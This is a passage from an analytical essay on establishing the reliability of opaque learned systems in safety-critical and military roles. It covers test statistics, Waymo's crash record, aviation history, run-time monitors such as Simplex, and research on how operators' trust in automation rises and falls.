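T = ln[C(1 − p) / ((1 − C)p)] / λ

If p is 50%, reaching 95% confidence takes about as much testing as before. If p is 90%, it takes a quarter as much, or about 7,500 hours for a target of one failure in 10,000 hours. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, testing a single unit would still take 85,000 years.

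Assessors can seldom state their beliefs so neatly. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 80% confident the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The calculation assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), high prior confidence could, with this method, reduce the test mileage a driverless car needs to a feasible level.

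The prior confidence must come from outside the test. A developer's past successes provide less of it than one might expect. If ten out of ten earlier products met the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, and only if it is truly similar to the others. Better evidence would be a long record for a nearly identical design, a proof of the properties that matter, or a design simple enough to check. Much of this evidence comes from inspection. With a large neural network, engineers have to rely on the quality of the data, accuracy on unseen examples, and whatever they can prove about the conventional parts around the network. That can justify some prior confidence, but hardly enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

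### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the largest civilian trial of a learned system in a safety-critical role. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers. The last column gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting, with 95% confidence, a 20% improvement on human drivers.

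| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it at 95% confidence | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time, and an outside study comparing them with human drivers could not draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

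In December 2025, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, objected that a fleet of 100 was arbitrary. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would cover 8.8 billion miles, another of RAND's figures, in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND had asked what developers can show *before* regulators allow mass use. With 100,000 cars on the road, mass use has already begun, and the public is bearing the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

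Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's own safety data. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone, than human drivers were estimated to have over the same distance in the same areas. Those percentages imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, and three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58.

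Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that the federal regulator requires, and it publishes the report numbers so others can repeat the work. The human figure is less certain because it comes from police records, adjusted for the streets Waymo uses and for unreported injury crashes. Even so, it would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference in injury crashes. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles with similar results, but Waymo's researchers wrote that too. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, but Waymo staff co-wrote that study.

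The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in those cities. It is not yet enough to show whether they have also had fewer deaths, which Waymo's main comparison combines with serious injuries. At the national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. A record of no deaths would give just under 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, and one death, whoever was to blame, would reduce that to 79%. There has been at least one death, in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo and killed a person in another car. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark, because it includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

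### When the system changes

These calculations all assume that the system stays the same and that later use resembles the test. Strigini, crediting the safety engineer Philip Koopman, calls such assumptions "normally wrong". He still finds the calculations useful, because a claim that fails under the best possible conditions will also fail under worse ones.

A software update breaks the first assumption. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that testing can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time. With conventional software, engineers can use traceability to find the parts a change affects and concentrate on those. Retraining a network can change every weight, so engineers have no comparable way to show that the rest of its behaviour is unchanged.

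Frequent updates also limit how much evidence can be gathered about any one version. Ten thousand units running day and night log about 7.3 million hours in a month. If the developer replaces the software every month, the strongest claim each version's own record can support is one failure in about 2.4 million hours, however many years the fleet has been running. The pooled record is still useful, but mainly as evidence of how well the developer makes and checks new versions. Waymo's 271 million miles are partly evidence of this kind. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it was moving its driving system to a new model of car, and it put specialists back on board during the move.

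### When the conditions change

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a program has a reliability only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Waymo's record varies even between the cities where it operates, from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. That record is weak evidence about driving through winter in Denver or on the left in London, both of which the company plans to do. Driving the same road repeatedly may also add less evidence than the mileage suggests, because successive miles are not independent tests.

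An enemy, unlike weather or traffic, looks for a system's weaknesses. Suppose software for spotting vehicles misses one in 10,000 in randomly chosen images, and all the ones it misses are under a certain pattern of netting. An enemy who discovers this can put the same netting on every vehicle, and the miss rate will approach 100% without any change to the software. The test measured how rarely that netting appeared in the images, which has little to do with how hard the weakness is for an enemy to find.

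Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, gives an example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people by having a group of marines walk around it. They then challenged the marines to reach the robot without being noticed. All eight succeeded, some by somersaulting across the open ground and two by hiding under a cardboard box. Engineers could retrain the robot to recognise a moving box, but they would then have a new version to test, and the marines could try something else.

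## How engineers come to rely on techniques they cannot fully explain

Engineers have sometimes used techniques they did not understand, although some critics of machine learning claim they never do. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of heat that explain it. Mine owners could still measure how much water it raised for the coal it burned. Engineers could not predict when a boiler would burst, but they fitted boilers with a valve that opened when the pressure passed a set point, whatever had caused the rise.

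Nuclear weapons are a more surprising case, because the physics behind them was well understood. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, recounts that Robert Oppenheimer expected three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones to solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. Less than three years after Los Alamos opened, it had about 3,000 technical staff. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, and concluded that designers depended heavily on judgement they had acquired on the job and could not fully write down. Test explosions showed whether that judgement was good. Many designers were uneasy about a ban on testing, which would leave them to rely on computer simulations.

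"Understanding" a technique can mean being able to explain why it works, or knowing the limits within which it works. Engineers have often used techniques they could not explain, but they have worked without knowing the limits only where failures did little harm, or where the failures that revealed those limits harmed other people.

### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to defend opaque diagnostic software. Critics wanted such software to justify its answers as a structural engineer can justify a bridge design. London replied that engineers can do this because they know fairly completely what causes a bridge to behave as it does, while doctors seldom have such knowledge about a patient. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half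 a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had some reason to expect each one to work. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths, and that it was even harder to justify because doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. He wanted regulators to approve software for specific tasks, after trials comparing it with existing care, and to check it again as medical practice changed.

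This argument is limited by what a trial can establish. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the trial shows only that the side effect probably affects fewer than one in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests. That is often good enough for a treatment, because the disease is dangerous too. The result also has to hold for later patients. It usually does if they resemble those in the trial, because human bodies change little from decade to decade and most diseases do not adapt to a drug. Bacteria do adapt, so an old antibiotic trial is a poor guide to whether the drug still works.

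London discusses a case in which a change of use, with no change to the software, would have made a neural network dangerous. The network predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated people with asthma as at lower risk than average. This was correct in the hospital records, because doctors had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients that treatment.

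London concluded that software should be validated for the exact decision it will support. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a slightly less accurate model that doctors could read and correct. Researchers had noticed the asthma pattern because a readable model trained on the same records contained it as a rule, and nobody could tell how many similar patterns the network held. Both responses seem right to me within their limits, but only London's can be used when no readable model is accurate enough.

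Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and was persuaded by the case against letting black-box software act on its own in medicine, but not by the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. London's argument supports relying on an opaque system when the task recurs, the outcomes become known and the conditions stay close to those of the trial. It gives much weaker support for military use, because an army cannot run a trial against the enemy it will meet in its next war.

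### Why airliners are reliable

Early commercial aviation was dangerous. In 1929 there were 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown (Downer 2017, *Book Review*). A modern airliner flies a million miles in about 2,000 hours, which takes it well under a year.

The sociologist John Downer starts from Butler and Finelli's point that testing cannot establish the reliability regulators require. Regulators also reason from redundancy, the use of spare parts that can take over from failed ones. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that this reasoning gives imperfect predictions too. Spare parts can fail together, as separately written programs can. In June 1982, for example, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped when it flew through volcanic ash over Indonesia. The crew restarted them after gliding down out of the ash.

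Yet airliners are extraordinarily reliable. In *Rational Accidents* (2023), Downer attributes this mainly to how the industry has developed them. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so experience with an older model remains relevant to the next. Airlines fly many similar aircraft for tens of millions of hours a year, long enough for rare faults to appear. When a fault causes a crash, investigators look for it, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of that type.

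Engineers have learned from fatal accidents. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in early 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked their fuselages. Engineers who knew about metal fatigue could still misjudge it decades later. In 1988 a large section of roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. The designers had expected a crack to stop at reinforcing strips, but many small cracks had joined up. Downer uses the term "rational accidents" for failures like this, which follow from beliefs that engineers had good reason to hold.

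Airliners have changed more than the phrase "stable designs" might suggest. Airbus introduced digital electronic flight controls on the A320 in 1988, and Boeing later built most of the 787's structure from composites, though both techniques had already been used in other aircraft, including military ones. It is also hard to separate the effect of slow change from that of strict software standards, good maintenance and better pilot training, because the industry adopted them together.

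A long history does not keep a design safe indefinitely. Boeing added new flight-control software to the decades-old 737, and the software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found it ominous that such a simple, preventable error could endanger a flight.

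Downer concludes that the history of airliners should make people doubt claims that other technologies almost never fail. A new technique has no record for engineers to learn from, and a calculated failure rate cannot replace one. Its developers can build up a record by using it where failures do little harm, but meanwhile they have to keep the design stable and find out when it fails. Airliner crashes are hard to miss, but if targeting software labels a farm truck as a missile launcher and a strike destroys the truck, there may be nobody on the ground who can report the mistake to the developers.

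### Users can be surer than makers

If engineers cannot explain a technique, a commander might take the confidence of experienced users as a guide. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, gives reason for caution. It describes a "certainty trough" in a graph of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from its making. The people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they have seen the awkward results and the assumptions. Uncertainty is lowest, forming the trough, among people who are committed to the technology but did not make it. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology.

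MacKenzie based this on interviews and documents about missile accuracy, which was open to real doubt. The United States had never fired an intercontinental missile over the Arctic at a Soviet target, so its engineers had to infer wartime accuracy from tests on other routes. Supporters of bombers were among the loudest doubters, including Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' reliability an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

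VIPER was a British microchip of the 1980s whose developers at the Ministry of Defence set out to prove mathematically that its detailed design matched its specification. Magazines called it "failsafe" and "mathematically perfect", and a businessman put much of his firm's limited capital into it. MacKenzie recounts that computer scientists in Cambridge and Texas, who worked on such proofs, sharply criticised the claim of proof. Sales were disappointing, and the businessman sued the ministry, but his company failed before the case reached a hearing.

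This evidence shows only that the pattern can occur. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) presents the curve as schematic, and nobody derived it from a survey measuring certainty at each distance. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with political interest. Goldwater doubted missiles because of his views on defence, regardless of his distance from the laboratory. The people who make a system are also not always its best judges. Climate modellers can grow attached to models they have spent years building, and a company selling software has reasons to keep its engineers' doubts private. Still, a commander's confidence in a system adds little evidence if it comes only from the programme office that bought it.

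Makers' doubts can also make a technology safer. When MacKenzie counted deaths from computer-related accidents up to the early 1990s, he found no more than about 2,000 worldwide, which seemed low for a technology so prone to error. He thought this was almost certainly because designers had distrusted computers, and so had been slow to put them in charge of dangerous processes and had surrounded them with mechanical interlocks and backup systems. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen without such precautions. Earlier models had hardware interlocks against overdoses, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died.

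### Two experimental aircraft

NASA's experience with adaptive flight control shows the value of such precautions. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, passed through air of very different densities. In thin air, a controller has to move the tail surfaces much further than in thick air to produce the same correction. The controller's gain is how far it moves them in response to a given error. Engineers usually work out the right gain for each speed and height in advance, but the MH-96 controller on the third X-15 found it in flight. It raised the gain until the surfaces were close to oscillating, then lowered it.

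Unlike a neural network, the MH-96 followed a rule that engineers could read, but they had no proof that the rule and the aircraft together would stay stable in every condition. The MH-96 worked well on earlier flights. On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance, which NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces to an experiment on board, upset the aircraft's systems during the climb. The plane peaked at about 261,000 feet and began to drift off its heading. Ground controllers, who had no heading display, told the pilot, Michael Adams, that he was in "real good shape", and 36 seconds later he reported a spin.

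The plane came out of the spin upside down, in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. Its gain was too high for the thickening air, and the controller failed to reduce it. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

The controller was only one of several causes of the X-15 accident. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) found in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that failures in the power supply and the instruments had also affected the pilot's decisions. The accident board recommended adding a heading display to the control room and testing future pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Researchers in adaptive control turned to designs whose stability they could prove, as *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes.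 NASA's Space Launch System rocket uses ideas from the X-15's controller, but its adaptive part only adjusts a conventional controller, within fixed limits.

NASA took a similar precaution in the 2000s, when it flew neural networks on a modified F-15. Their weights changed during flight to help the aircraft cope with damage nobody had planned for. The networks added corrections to another controller's commands, and a limiter restricted the size of those corrections and how fast they could grow. If the aircraft went outside set limits, the experimental system disengaged and the F-15's ordinary controls took over.

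In one test, engineers simulated a jammed tail surface while pilots flew in formation with another aircraft. The networks generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements reinforced each other. NASA could learn this safely because the pilots could switch back to a conventional controller. Engineers could set the limits on the networks without explaining the networks' weights, but the limits did not make the networks perform well.

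### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor extends this idea. It is a simple, checkable mechanism that watches an opaque component and takes over when a safety limit is near. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. For an aircraft, it works like this:

1. The opaque controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
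2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and direction from sensors that do not depend on the controller.
3. It calculates whether a simple fallback manoeuvre could still save the aircraft if the command went ahead until the next check.
4. If so, a switch passes the command to the control surfaces.
5. If not, the switch disconnects the opaque controller and the fallback flies the aircraft to safety.
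6. Once the aircraft is well clear of danger, the switch can return control.

If the fallback can save the aircraft now, and the monitor blocks any command that would leave the fallback unable to save it at the next check, then the fallback can save the aircraft at every check. This is true however badly the opaque controller behaves, but engineers still have to inspect the monitor, switch, fallback and sensors thoroughly.

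For an aircraft diving towards level ground, the boundary is a height. If the aircraft flies at speed v in a dive of angle γ, takes t seconds to begin its recovery and then pulls up at n times the force of gravity g, the fallback needs roughly this much height:

height = v × sin γ × t + v² × (1 − cos γ) / (g × (n − 1)) + margin

An aircraft diving at 200 metres a second and an angle of 30 degrees loses 150 metres of height during a delay of 1.5 seconds. It loses about another 137 metres while pulling up at five times the force of gravity. With a margin of 50 metres, the monitor has to act at a height of about 340 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so it works equally well for a faulty network and an unconscious pilot. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which has flown on operational F-16s since 2014, applies the same principle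 to human pilots, who came to accept it over time.

The margin is hard to choose because an error in the terrain map could be fatal if the margin is too small, but a monitor with too large a margin will interrupt safe low flying, and people may remove it. MacKenzie describes an airline that had declined to fit ground-proximity warnings to its A320s, partly because it thought they gave too many false alarms. One of those aircraft flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew had probably confused two settings that looked similar on the display, and they got no warning that they were close to the ground.

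### Why a monitor cannot check an identification

A run-time monitor must be able to detect a danger in time, using measurements that engineers trust, and respond with an action that is safe from wherever the aircraft is. Avoiding the ground usually meets both conditions. The terrain is mapped and does not move, instruments can measure height and speed, and climbing is nearly always safe. The X-15 shows how the second condition can fail. Its pilots had no established way to recover from a spin at five times the speed of sound, so a monitor that acted only once the spin had begun would have had no reliable fallback. It would have had to act earlier, when the heading began to drift.

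Target identification fails the first condition in a more basic way. To recognise that a network has wrongly labelled a truck as a missile launcher, a monitor would have to identify the vehicle correctly, which is the network's own task. If engineers had a simple, checkable program that could do this reliably, they would use it instead of the network.

Engineers can build partial checks, such as a monitor that flags an image unlike the training data or a case in which two networks disagree. But both networks may still misidentify a truck that looks ordinary, and deciding what counts as "unlike the training data" usually takes another learned component. Simple rules work better for other limits, such as blocking a strike outside an approved area, near a listed hospital or after a set time. Those rules can reduce the harm from a wrong identification, but they can still allow a strike on a misidentified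 truck inside the approved area.

The second condition depends on the mission. Planners choosing a building to strike next week can usually hold fire and look again. A ship's crew that may be 30 seconds from a missile strike cannot treat holding fire as safe, but firing may destroy an airliner. They have no height formula to set a boundary between the two errors. They have to judge how likely the identification is to be right, and with an opaque system that judgement depends largely on how far they trust the system.

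## How an operator's trust rises and falls

A ship's crew may have seconds to decide whether to rely on a system, but their trust in it has usually built up over weeks of training and use. Psychologists have studied how such trust develops since the 1980s, often with volunteers running simulated factories. In their 2004 review, Lee and See combined this work into a model of what trust depends on and how it changes.

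### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the evidence behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, which helps an operator judge whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. An officer might trust radar software because its labels have been right all month, because an engineer has explained the rules behind them, or because its makers designed it for the kind of airspace the officer is monitoring.

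An officer cannot base trust in a neural network on its process, because nobody can say what rule it followed when it labelled a shape as a launcher. The officer has to rely on the network's record and its purpose, meaning what its designers intended it to do. With a general-purpose language model, purpose is also weak evidence, because its designers did not build it for one particular job.

Losing one kind of evidence also weakens the others, because people use each to interpret the rest. An officer who knows that radar software relies on speed can guess that its good record will not hold for slow drones. Lee and See also cite research finding that trust between people could be quite stable when it had several bases and volatile when it had only one. If this is also true of trust in machines, trust in an opaque system should swing more with its latest results.

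*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) suggests that people care about process. In its experiment, eighty people had 20 seconds at a time to count marked circles on a mostly hidden grid, helped by a software searcher whose path they could see. Some searchers swept the grid row by row, some wandered at random, and some went straight to the marked circles. Each reported 20%, 50% or 100% of what it had found. An earlier analysis by the group found that people gave higher trust ratings to more capable searchers and to those whose movements were easier to follow. The second preference may be partly practical, since it is easier to divide the work with a searcher whose next move is obvious.

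### How trust and reliance feed each other

In Lee and See's model, whether operators use automation depends on their trust in it, their workload, their self-confidence and other factors. They see how it performs by using it, and this changes how much they trust it and so whether they use it next time.

This loop can reinforce an operator's initial misjudgement. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller and runs the pump by hand never sees the controller work, so has little reason to trust it more. One who trusts it watches it less closely and may miss its occasional faults. Lee and See suggest that this is why two operators with slightly different first impressions can end up at opposite extremes, one using only automatic control and the other only manual. Software that gives advice is different, because an officer can see how it labels a shape without acting on the label. But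 the label helps the officer judge the software only if somebody later finds out what the shape was.

The model describes trust in terms of calibration (how well trust matches capability), resolution (how far it varies with capability) and specificity (whether it follows the particular part of the system and the particular moment). An operator who stops trusting a faulty pump but still trusts the heater shows functional specificity, while one who trusts a camera less in fog shows temporal specificity.

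### The pasteurisation plant

Much of the early evidence comes from a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant. Volunteers could switch a controller between automatic and manual at any time, so researchers could record their choices as well as how much they said they trusted the controller.

In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray varied how well a pump responded to its controls and how well its display showed what it was doing. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed, and fell at any sign of incompetence. They took over by hand when they did not trust the automation, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. A small error that varied unpredictably reduced trust more than a large constant one, which makes sense because an operator can correct for a pump that always runs 10% slow.

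Lee and Moray tracked how trust changed from trial to trial in a 1992 study of a simulated orange-juice plant with two pumps and a heater. Volunteers completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed on trial 26 and then worked normally again. From about trial 40 it failed on every trial for a whole day.

The operators' trust rose slowly while the plant ran well and dropped sharply at each fault. After the single failure, trust recovered over several trials. During the lasting fault, it declined until the operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. The fault did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

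The ratings may reflect the wording of the question as well as the operators' feelings. Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions told volunteers to assess the plant's predictability and dependability along with their faith and trust in it. That could have led them to tie their trust closely to the plant's output and ignore other causes of a bad result.

A later study did not replicate Muir and Moray's finding that trust in a new machine is based first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the attempt as failed.

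*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) reports two experiments with the plant, one of them on only 12 students, and a third in a driving simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust in all three. The experiments confirmed that trust grows with use and recovers after a fault if the machine runs without error afterwards, but faults had a relatively small effect on trust in the plant.

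### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings in their 1992 study. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give it in this form:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance (its output divided by its input), and F records whether there was a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, the φ's set how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random noise.

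The first term makes trust slow to change. In an invented example, φ₁ is 0.6 and one fault immediately lowers trust by 3 points. If the fault has no other after-effects, trust will be 1.8 points below its normal level on the next trial, then 1.1, then 0.6. An operator who sees a result every few minutes soon adjusts to a change in the machine, but the trust of an officer who seldom learns whether a target was real may still be based on how last year's version of the software performed.

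The equation describes the ratings but does not explain them. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it gives no reason why the influences should simply add up, and that researchers must redefine performance and faults for each new task. In the equation, a gain in performance also raises trust by as much as an equal loss lowers it. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) instead switches between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance.

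### Failures count for more than successes

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the difference between gains and losses in trust. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then tested them on 40 pairs, asking which picture in each pair they had seen before. For each pair, people gave an initial answer, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

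The aid's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it. An operator who tracked the aid's success rate would react in roughly the same way, so this need not be a bias. If an aid has been right nine times out of ten, another success raises its rate from 90% to 91%, while a failure lowers it to 82%.

People's own results also affected their ratings, which is harder to justify. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong than when the person caught the mistake, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. If officers react in the same way, a team that catches most of its software's errors may keep trusting it more than its accuracy justifies.

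### Trust compared with self-confidence

Whether volunteers used the automation depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. John Lee, who later wrote the 2004 review with See, studied this in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). He had volunteers rate both their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand. They were more likely to choose automatic control when their trust was high and their self-confidence low, and manual control when the reverse was true.

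A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. These figures are high for a psychological model, though including a personal bias for each operator makes a close fit easier.

Lee and See describe a similar pattern outside the plant, in a study of a car navigation aid. The aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. But self-confidence can be misplaced. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

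### When rejecting the better aid is rational

Comparing trust with self-confidence is a sensible way to decide if both are accurate. Suppose an officer has to say whether each vehicle is a launcher or a truck. The officer is right 80% of the time and a software aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of every 100 vehicles, the results are:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
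|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 72 | 8 |
| Officer wrong | 18 | 2 |

An officer who always follows the aid gets 90 answers right. The officer and the aid disagree about 26 vehicles, and choosing correctly in every disagreement would raise the total to 98. But the aid is right in 18 of those 26 cases, or about 69%, so an officer who cannot tell which 18 they are does best by always following the aid.

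To do better, the officer needs to know something about the particular vehicle. Suppose the officer correctly identifies 95% of pictures of a certain kind, while the aid is still right 90% of the time. When they disagree about such a picture, the aid is right only about 32% of the time, so the officer should overrule it. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the officer should follow their own judgement or the aid's, whichever is more accurate for that kind of picture.

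Unequal costs change the answer. Let F again be the harm from following wrong advice and R the harm from rejecting right advice. Over the 26 disagreements, always following the aid costs 8 × F and always rejecting it costs 18 × R. Rejecting is cheaper when

F > 18/8 × R = 2.25 × R

An officer who thinks that wrongly following the aid is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it should therefore overrule it whenever they disagree, even though the aid is more accurate than the officer. An officer with nothing else to go on should reject software that is right 90% of the time only if wrongly following it is more than nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The threshold is lower here because the officer's own contrary judgement is evidence that the aid is wrong.

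When the officer and the aid disagree, the aid's chance of being right also depends on which vehicle it reports. Suppose one vehicle in ten is a launcher, and the officer and the aid are each as accurate on launchers as on trucks. When the aid reports a launcher and the officer sees a truck, the aid is right 20% of the time, because there are many more trucks to mislabel. When the aid reports a truck and the officer sees a launcher, the aid is right about 95% of the time. An officer who often overrules "launcher" and hardly ever overrules "truck" may therefore be using the aid well, though a researcher who counted only rejections might call it algorithm aversion.

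Assuming independent errors overstates the value of a second opinion, because smoke or camouflage can fool the officer and the aid together. If both were wrong about 6 vehicles in 100 instead of 2, the officer would get at most 94 right, even by choosing correctly every time the two disagreed.

### How researchers measure trust, and why the measures disagree

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people about it. One widely used questionnaire, from 2000, has 12 items. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues have validated it for current AI systems and produced a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on it. A questionnaire at the end of a session doesn't show how trust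 changed during it, so Lee and Moray, like Yang's group, asked for ratings after every trial.

Behavioural measures of trust include whether people switch a system on, how long they leave it in control, and how often they change an answer to match its advice. Researchers can also record brain activity, skin conductance, heartbeat and eye movements without interrupting the operator.

These measures often give different results, because a rating is a considered opinion, while behaviour also depends on workload, risk and other circumstances at the time. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that trust and reliance generally rise and fall together, but the strength of the link varies widely. An officer with 40 targets waiting may accept more of the software's suggestions than one with four, even if both trust it equally.

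Physiological signals are hard to interpret because their meaning depends on the task. A jump in skin conductance may come from distrust of the software or from alarm at an approaching missile. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* suggests that the brain activity accompanying trust may also differ between technologies, so a pattern found with one system may not apply to another.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, found no consensus on the definition of trust. Researchers who treat trust as an attitude will choose different measures from those who treat it as a willingness to act, and will get different results.

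### What matters most across studies

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, link trust mainly to a system's performance. A 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots found that the robot's own characteristics, especially how well it performed, had the strongest association with trust. The surroundings had a moderate association, and there was little evidence that the characteristics of the person mattered.

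The same group later extended its work to automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), which drew 164 comparisons from 30 experiments. That is more than five comparisons per experiment on average, so they are not 164 independent pieces of evidence. Pooled results also depend on what researchers chose to vary. Reliability is easy to change in a simulation, while an operator's training or a unit's habits are not. Most volunteers also have little to lose, although vulnerability is part of Lee and See's definition of trust. *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction* argues that studies of robots often overlook vulnerability too.

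Other evidence suggests that a trusting personality matters less than one might expect. Earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people's general propensity to trust did not predict how far they relied on AI advice. In a 1993 experiment described by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. So an armed force probably could not prevent over-reliance simply by choosing sceptical operators. Operators' experience may matter more, since another study found that pilots who were used to automation trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

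### Trust in language models

Users of a language model often lack the feedback that operators had in the pasteurisation plant. A pump fault affected the plant during the trial, whereas a wrong answer from a language model can read just like a right one. People may then base their trust on other things, such as the model's friendly manner.

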